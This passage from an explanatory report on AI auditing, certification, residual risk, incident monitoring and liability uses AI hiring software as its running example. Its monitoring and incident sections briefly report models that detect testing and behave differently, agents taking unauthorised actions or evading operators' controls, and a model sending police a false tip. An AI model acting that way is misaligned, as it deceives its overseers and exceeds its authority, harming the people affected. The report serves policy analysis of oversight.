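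The developer still chooses its auditor and could hire a different one after a critical report. The penalty for skipping the audit or violating the framework is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The published report may worry developers more than the fine, because customers and journalists can read it.

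California's SB 813 was originally much stronger. In an early version, private organisations would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that later versions dropped this presumption. A later plan for a state commission to set standards for AI auditors also disappeared.

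The law that remains, dated 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to act by 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations will have to report annually to the agency and the legislature, but nobody has to hire one. BSA, a trade association for software companies, thought the scheme premature but welcomed August amendments clarifying that developers and deployers need no audit to operate in California.

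California may therefore end up with approved certifiers that few companies hire. The legal presumption would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have left victims to bear the losses from a certifier's mistakes. Without the presumption, demand for certification will have to come from buyers, insurers or later laws.

A related bill, AB 1405, would ban auditors from retaliating against employees who report breaches, according to a 2025 analysis for the California Legislature. The California State Assembly's analysis describes a state fund for enrolling auditors and defines a "covered audit" as one that state statute requires an independent third party to conduct. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* gives the same definition. Under that definition, the bill's reach would depend on other laws making audits compulsory,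 which SB 813 does not do.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Unlike the state laws, the accord applies nationwide, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment.

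### Does checking change what happens?

A certificate may help customers identify companies that were already careful, or it may make companies more careful. Research on workplace injuries helps separate these effects because companies must record injuries whether or not they are certified.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, with similar companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

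In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) used injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to study OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard. They found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. After certification, injuries and illnesses fell by a further 20% compared with what would otherwise have happened, and cases in which workers had to change or restrict their duties fell by 24%.

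Neither study assigned certificates at random, so some unmeasured difference between the companies could explain part of the results. But together the studies suggest that a management system helps most with the harm it was designed to address. That is only partly encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers many areas, from data quality to suppliers. A company could improve its management of AI in many ways without much changing its rate of wrong rejections.

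Who pays the auditor also seems to matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others re-measure some of the results. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

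In both AI certification and the Illinois audits, the company under examination selects and pays the examiner, which is what caused the trouble in Gujarat. The Gujarat market was unusually bad, though, and an auditor with an international reputation has more to lose from a false report. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. A state could adopt the assigned auditors and random re-checks without changing the rest of the law.

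### New York's experiment with hiring tools

Under Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit calculates an "impact ratio" between groups, much like the comparison of women's and men's chances at Jobindex. A tool that puts forward 40% of men and 30% of women has a ratio of 0.75 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool, but may face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

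For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Some of the others may not have broken the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer in effect decides whether its own tool does so. If an employer concludes that its recruiters make the real decisions and publishes nothing, an outsider can't distinguish it from one that has no tool or is ignoring the law. The ICO later found that British employers often made the same judgement wrongly but in good faith. Employers also have an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply, because publishing a bad ratio could help an applicant sue.

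In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The city's consumer protection department had relied mostly on complaints and had received only two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

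Most applicants don't know which software scored them or whether anyone audited it, so one should expect only about two complaints no matter how many employers broke the law. A regulator that waits for complaints about hiring software will conclude that there are few problems. The comparison of the 32 companies also suggests that expertise and persistence matter as much as legal powers, since both sets of officials were checking compliance with the same law.

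### What carries over to AI

The evidence from factories is encouraging about checks where the harm was visible, somebody had to record it, and the employer bore some of the cost. Some uses of AI meet these conditions. If a warehouse robot injures a worker, the injury goes into the same records that Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel used. But no such record is kept when a nurse is wrongly rejected, so a certified company could make as many wrong rejections as its competitors without anyone noticing.

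Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the harm caused by AI systems from certified and uncertified companies. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared only in December 2023, the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, and companies that seek a certificate early are probably more careful than average. The comptroller's report is the most direct recent evidence on compulsory checks, but it covers the enforcement of one city's law and doesn't show whether the employers that did commission audits treated applicants more fairly afterwards.

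A public body could start to fill this gap without waiting for accident records. It could send the same few hundred test applications, including some with unusual layouts, through hiring systems from certified and uncertified suppliers, and count the wrong rejections. It could then repeat the test a year later, after some of the uncertified suppliers had obtained certificates, to see whether those suppliers had improved more than the rest.

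## What happens to risks and duties that remain uncovered?

A supplier whose hiring software does well in such a test will still reject some good applicants. Four kinds of gap can remain after everyone has done their part, and each needs a different response:

| What remains | In the hiring example | Who deals with it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk left after controls | Recruiters miss some wrong rejections | The provider | Accept the risk, reduce it further or keep the system off the market |
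| A legal duty with no standard | The oversight standard is unfinished | The provider, and possibly the European Commission | Other evidence of compliance, or specifications from the Commission |
| A missing control | Nobody can reliably explain a score | The provider or the deployer | A substitute control, a dated plan, a narrower use or no deployment |
| A harm nobody foresaw | The software starts to favour CVs written by a new chatbot | Whoever notices it, then the provider, the authorities and the standards body | Monitoring, incident reports and a revised standard |

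A control that two companies have each left to the other belongs in the third row until one of them accepts it.

### The risk that controls leave behind

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires it to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. prEN 18228, the draft European standard on risk management, has one process for setting the acceptance criteria for individual hazards and another for setting those for the whole system.

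Suppose the software company has retrained its model to read unusual CV layouts. Under clause 9.3 of the draft, the company then evaluates the remaining risk. If the software still misreads 2% of those CVs and the company's limit is 1%, the company needs another control, such as sending a recruiter any CV that the software can't fully read. Clause 9.4 covers the "completeness of risk control", and clause 10 covers the overall residual risk.

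These steps come from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Its completeness step checks that the manufacturer has considered the risks from every hazardous situation it identified. The accompanying guidance also has a step for risks that the controls themselves create, according to the contents list from DIN, the German standards body. For example, the retrained model might read two-column CVs correctly but start to misread scanned ones.

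The overall judgement is necessary because small risks add up. Imagine that the company finds ten independent hazards, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing serious harm at a given employer. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0009996, or about 1 in 1,000

If the company's limit for a single hazard is 1 in 5,000, all ten hazards pass easily. But if its limit for the whole system is 1 in 2,000, the system fails, and the company has to remove about half of the hazards or halve the chance of each. Without an overall limit, a company could also pass by splitting one hazard into several. A 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading CVs would exceed the limit for one hazard, but the company could list ten CV layouts as separate hazards, each with a chance of about 1 in 10,000, and accept them all.

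The overall risk also grows with the number of customers. If each of 200 employers had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm in a year, the chance of serious harm at one or more of them would be about 18%. But they all use the same model, so a fault is likely to affect many of them at once. A year with no harm is therefore more likely than if the risks were independent, but a bad year would be much worse.

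A company that adds up only the risks of individual weaknesses can also underestimate the total, because an attack that combines them is a separate scenario. Oriel STAT A MATRIX, a consultancy for medical device makers, gives the example of an insulin pump with several small security weaknesses. Each may be acceptable alone, but together they could let a hacker take control of the pump and harm the patient.

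There is no obvious way to combine the risk of a privacy breach with the risk of a wrong rejection into one overall risk. *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, suggests comparing a medical device with similar ones on the market and asking experts from several fields for their judgement. The manufacturer may use different criteria for the overall risk than for individual risks, but both must follow from its policy on acceptable risk. If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer must add controls.

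The AI draft follows the same logic, according to *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026) by VDE, a German electrical engineering association that sells advice on the standard. A provider may not sell a system whose overall residual risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, the provider documents the remaining risk and describes it in the instructions for use.

This calculation leaves out some risks, because Article 9 covers only those that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or by supplying technical information. If a manager at the employer tells recruiters to stop reversing rejections, the provider can do little to prevent it. This limit is fair to the provider, but it means that an "acceptable" overall residual risk under the Act can be lower than the risk an applicant faces.

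### Who may accept the risk?

Article 9 requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who decides. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228 assigns that judgment to the provider, and for most sensitive uses no outsider has to agree before the system goes on sale.

In US federal agencies, a single senior official decides whether to authorise a system. NIST's Risk Management Framework, which is older than its AI framework and covers information systems in general, calls this person the "authorizing official". The official receives the system's security and privacy plans, the assessors' findings and a list of unresolved weaknesses before deciding. The official may delegate much of the preparation, but must personally make the decision and sign it.

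An official's signature makes it harder for the agency to claim later that nobody made the decision. It also gives the official a reason to ask awkward questions, because their name will be on the document if something goes wrong. The framework therefore makes the decision more accountable, but it is still not independent because the official works for the agency that wants the system.

In the EU, a regulator can overrule a provider's decision to accept a risk, even after the system is on the market. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the regulator can require the company to address the risk. The regulator has to find out about the risk first.

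### A legal duty with no standard

If the duty on human oversight takes effect before the standard is ready, the software company has to prove compliance another way. It could write its own specification, test whether recruiters catch planted errors, and explain in its technical documentation why the results satisfy Article 14. An unfinished European standard or an international one may help it choose the tests, but the company still bears the burden of proof.

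The Commission can also write the missing rules itself, as "common specifications". The European Commission's *Article 41* allows this only if the Commission has requested a standard and at least one of these problems has arisen:

- No European standards body accepted the request.
- The standards bodies missed the deadline.
- The standards do not adequately address fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

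In addition, the Commission can adopt common specifications only if the Official Journal has not yet published a reference to a standard covering the requirements, and the Commission does not expect it to do so "within a reasonable period". The second condition makes common specifications a poor remedy for ordinary delay. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline but are still working on the drafts, and the EU has since postponed the duties those drafts support. A longer postponement makes it easier to argue that a standard will arrive within a reasonable period.

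The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum before it adopts common specifications, and a committee of member states votes on them. Providers that follow them are presumed to conform to the requirements the specifications cover, while other providers must justify that their own solutions are at least equivalent. When the Official Journal publishes the reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirements, the Commission repeals the overlapping specifications, so a company might have to adapt its documentation twice.

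Common specifications would not cover the employer's own duties, because Article 41 applies to the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of general-purpose model developers, and a deployer's duties are in a different part of the Act. An employer that wants to know how much training a recruiter needs has to rely on the supplier's instructions, guidance from authorities and its own judgement.

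A harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, for working out which legal duties the standard covers. A table in the annex matches the articles of the law to the clauses of the standard. In prEN 18228, one row might pair Article 9(5), on acceptable residual risk, with clauses 9.3 and 10. If an article is missing from the table, meeting the standard creates no presumption of conformity with that article. The table can also note that a clause covers an article only partly.

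prEN 18228's annex is only informative, but companies should read it before the rest of the standard, because it shows what they would gain by conforming. A provider need not apply the whole standard to benefit. The European Commission noted in its request for the standards that the presumption also applies to "parts thereof", so a company can follow the clauses that suit its product and prove the rest separately.

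The AI Act needs about ten standards, so reading each annex will not reveal every gap between them. CEN and CENELEC are preparing a technical report that explains how the standards relate to each other and to the Act. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* says the report will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) includes a table of which standards may help to show compliance with which requirements. A company can use such a table to find duties with no standard listed and start collecting its own evidence early.

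### When a control is missing

A compensating control replaces a control that an organisation can't use. It has to serve the same objective and give comparable protection. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, adds that a control it already requires doesn't count as compensation for another one. If the employer must already keep logs, it can't offer them as a substitute for the second reader.

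If the software can't explain why an applicant scored 52, the employer could hide the score and have a recruiter judge the application from scratch. This might catch more wrong rejections than an explanation would, because the recruiter would have no score to defer to. But it would not meet the duty in Article 14 to make the system's output interpretable as far as is appropriate. Because one control may serve several objectives, a substitute that meets one of them can leave others unmet.

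When an organisation can fix a weakness but hasn't done so yet, it can write a dated plan. US federal agencies call this a "plan of action and milestones". It lists the weakness, the work needed, the people and money available, and the date for each step. For the hiring software, it might read:

**Author's illustration**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The software misreads two-column CVs |
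| Until it is fixed | A recruiter reads every two-column CV |
| First milestone | The supplier delivers a corrected model by 31 January |
| Second milestone | The employer tests it on 300 old CVs by 28 February |
| If a date passes | The employer stops using the software for nursing vacancies |

Without the last row, the employer could keep postponing the dates. The second row matters just as much, because a promise to repair the software in February doesn't help someone who applies in December.

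A plan to fix a breach of the AI Act does not excuse it. Once the high-risk duties apply, a system must meet the requirements when it goes on the market, so a provider can't sell one that fails Article 14 and promise to add oversight later. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, includes a clause on "nonconformities", or failures to meet a requirement. Such a clause helps a company organise the repair, but the legal duty still applies in the meantime.

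If nobody can build the control or a good substitute, the provider can narrow the system's intended use. It could sell the software only for vacancies with a standard application form, which would remove the problem of unusual layouts. The provider still has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If half of its customers will obviously upload CVs anyway, a warning in the instructions is not enough, and the software should reject them.

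The last option is not to deploy the system. Amazon took this option with an experimental hiring tool, Reuters reported in 2018. Its engineers had trained the tool on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers made it neutral to these terms, but they could not guarantee that it wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

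Reuters reported that Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Whichever account is right, human review would have been a weak substitute for the missing control, because people in later experiments readily followed biased recommendations.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

A provider can't choose a control for a hazard it hasn't thought of. Suppose applicants begin to use a new chatbot to write their CVs, and the hiring software ranks CVs in that chatbot's style higher. Applicants who write their own CVs then fall in the ranking. The software hasn't changed, so repeating last year's tests on last year's CVs wouldn't reveal the problem.

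Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, explain why testing before release can't replace monitoring. Laboratory tests leave out much of what happens in real use, and the same input can produce different outputs. Some models have even detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers for NIST and held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system:

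- still does what its owner intended
- provides a consistent service
- works well for the people who use it
- withstands attacks and misuse
- complies with the rules
- benefits people on a large scale

They found that best practices, proven methods and even a common vocabulary were still at an early stage. Unsettled questions included who should monitor a system, how often, and how much people should check by hand. In the chatbot example, the employer may be the only one who sees the new CVs. Article 9 requires the provider to use data from its monitoring to look for new risks, but the provider can do this only if its customers supply that data.

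When monitoring reveals a serious incident, the provider may have to report it to an authority. The AI Act's general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and some other cases. A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

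Many failures of hiring software would not have to be reported to the authority. Ranking women lower because of their sex would probably breach a duty to protect fundamental rights, but ranking people lower because they had written their own CVs might not, even if hundreds lost interviews. The provider should still correct the fault, but the authority might never hear of it and so could not warn other suppliers.

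American guidance also has a gap here. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to incident response, as guidance for cybersecurity incidents, but the hiring software could harm applicants without anyone attacking it. NIST brought together more than 400 people on 14 May 2026 to discuss such problems and later published the findings in its report IR 8621.

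According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants said that ordinary monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised actions. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the system can respond differently each time. The records they need may belong to a model developer or cloud company, so participants wanted contracts to guarantee notice of incidents and access to evidence. Keeping these records conflicts with privacy, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, points out. For example, storing everything that recruiters and applicants type into a system helps investigators but creates another store of sensitive information.

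NIST plans several changes in response:

| Document or group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| SP 800-61, Part A | Cybersecurity incidents involving AI |
| SP 800-61, possible Part B | Misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm |
| SP 800-92, on logs | Possible additions on what to record about models and their use |
| SP 800-150, on information sharing | Possible additions on technical evidence and the context of an incident |
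| A community of interest | Lessons from incidents and exercises, to guide later publications |

Part B would matter most to applicants, but NIST has said only that it is possible, and none of this work has a deadline. According to NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, the planned work on misuse and malfunction concentrates on harm to national security and public safety, so a case like that of the wrongly rejected nurse is unlikely to be addressed first. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA did publish voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or evaluation, ExecutiveGov reports.

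Incident reports are useful to others only if they are comparable. ISO and IEC are working on ISO/IEC 25870, which covers the data an AI incident report should contain. Workshop slides published by NIST show that the project has compared existing schemes, including those for cybersecurity weaknesses and faulty medical devices. If every report named the model version, for example, an authority could see that complaints from five employers had started with the same update.

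Slow detection and reporting of incidents is another problem. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, gives examples from 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Mitiga sells security monitoring, so it benefits if companies fear such delays. However, The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, also concluded that organisations detect AI incidents too late and that much of their capacity to respond exists only on paper.

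The final step is to change the standard so that later providers look for the hazard from the start. prEN 18228 already calls for providers to collect information after sale, review it and act on it. But a provider's incident report goes to an authority, and the committee that writes the standard may learn of the problem only if someone passes the report on. A revision can then take years. In the meantime, authorities can publish warnings and providers can change their own tests.

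### What liability and insurance add

Standards and monitoring are meant to prevent harm, but they do not compensate people who are harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, that they place on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person does not have to prove the manufacturer was careless. If they show that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes it was defective.

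A manufacturer can usually avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This test is stricter than the "state of the art" in prEN 18228, because a court looks at the most advanced knowledge available, even if it is still experimental. A provider could therefore conform to the standard and still have to pay if a published experiment had revealed the defect. If nobody could have discovered it, the victim may have to bear the loss, although EU countries can remove this defence in some circumstances.

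The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover a lost job opportunity, so it would help a patient injured by a diagnostic system but not a nurse wrongly rejected by hiring software. The nurse would have to rely on other law, such as the ban on discrimination, and would normally claim against the employer. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

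American courts are considering whether companies that supply hiring software can be liable for discrimination, as well as the employers that use it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man sued Workday for discrimination because, he said, employers using its screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If this theory prevails, suppliers will have a stronger financial reason to look for bias before their customers do.

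Insurance spreads the cost of a claim and can guarantee that money is available to pay it. It may also encourage prevention, because an insurer can ask for test results and charge more when they are poor. If an insurer expected one claim of €500,000 per 1,000 customers each year, it would have to charge each customer at least €500 plus a share of its own costs. A customer that could prove its risk was half as large could ask to pay less.

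Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect, and most job applicants who are wrongly rejected never make one. An insurer would therefore have little reason to charge more to an employer that rejects twice as many good applicants, unless the rejections suggested discrimination and a possible lawsuit. Insurers can also decline to cover a risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard policy wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI. An organisation that accepted a residual risk because it had insurance should check that its policy still covers that risk.

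### Can a company accept a risk for someone else?

The usual objection to this arrangement is that the party accepting the risk often doesn't bear it. In the earlier example, about 22 of the 880 applicants whose applications nobody read deserved an interview. The employer saved the time needed to read the applications, and the software company made a sale. The 22 applicants got nothing in return, and nobody asked them whether 2.5% was acceptable.

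Copying the risk-management method from medical devices makes it easy to overlook whether the people who bear a risk also benefit from it. Under ISO 14971, if a residual risk is too high and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer can examine whether the medical benefits outweigh it. A patient with a pacemaker bears the risk but also receives most of the benefit. The contents page of prEN 18228 lists no separate clause on benefits, although *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes a similar test that weighs an AI application's benefits against its potential harm. If that test counts everyone's benefits together, an employer's savings from an AI hiring tool could justify wrongly rejecting almost any number of applicants. It would be fairer to ask what the applicants themselves gain, such as a quicker answer or a better chance than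 a tired recruiter would give them.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that somebody has to decide, and that the provider knows the system best. A company can't ask every future applicant for consent, and banning useful software because a few of them might refuse would be odd. The law also limits the provider's choices. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the legislator and the Commission have already assessed risks in the abstract to decide which uses to ban and which to regulate strictly. Article 9 then requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so they may not pick a limit after seeing the result.

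These replies justify letting the provider make the first decision, but they don't show that the limit it sets is fair. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that such judgements need civic legitimacy, through detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. They were writing about a draft, but the final Act still doesn't define "acceptable".

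Liability is another way to address uncovered risks, but it gives a company little reason to be careful when applicants can't trace a rejection to its software. It also does little for people who had no connection with the system. TechRadar reports that four large developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents with AI agents between July and October 2026, and that about half affected an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

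The provider could publish each significant risk it has accepted alongside its criteria, with the reason and the name of the executive who signed. The Act already requires the provider to describe known risks in its instructions, but those go to the employer. If applicants could also read that the provider expected 25 in every 1,000 unread rejections to be wrong, they would have a reason to ask for a human review.
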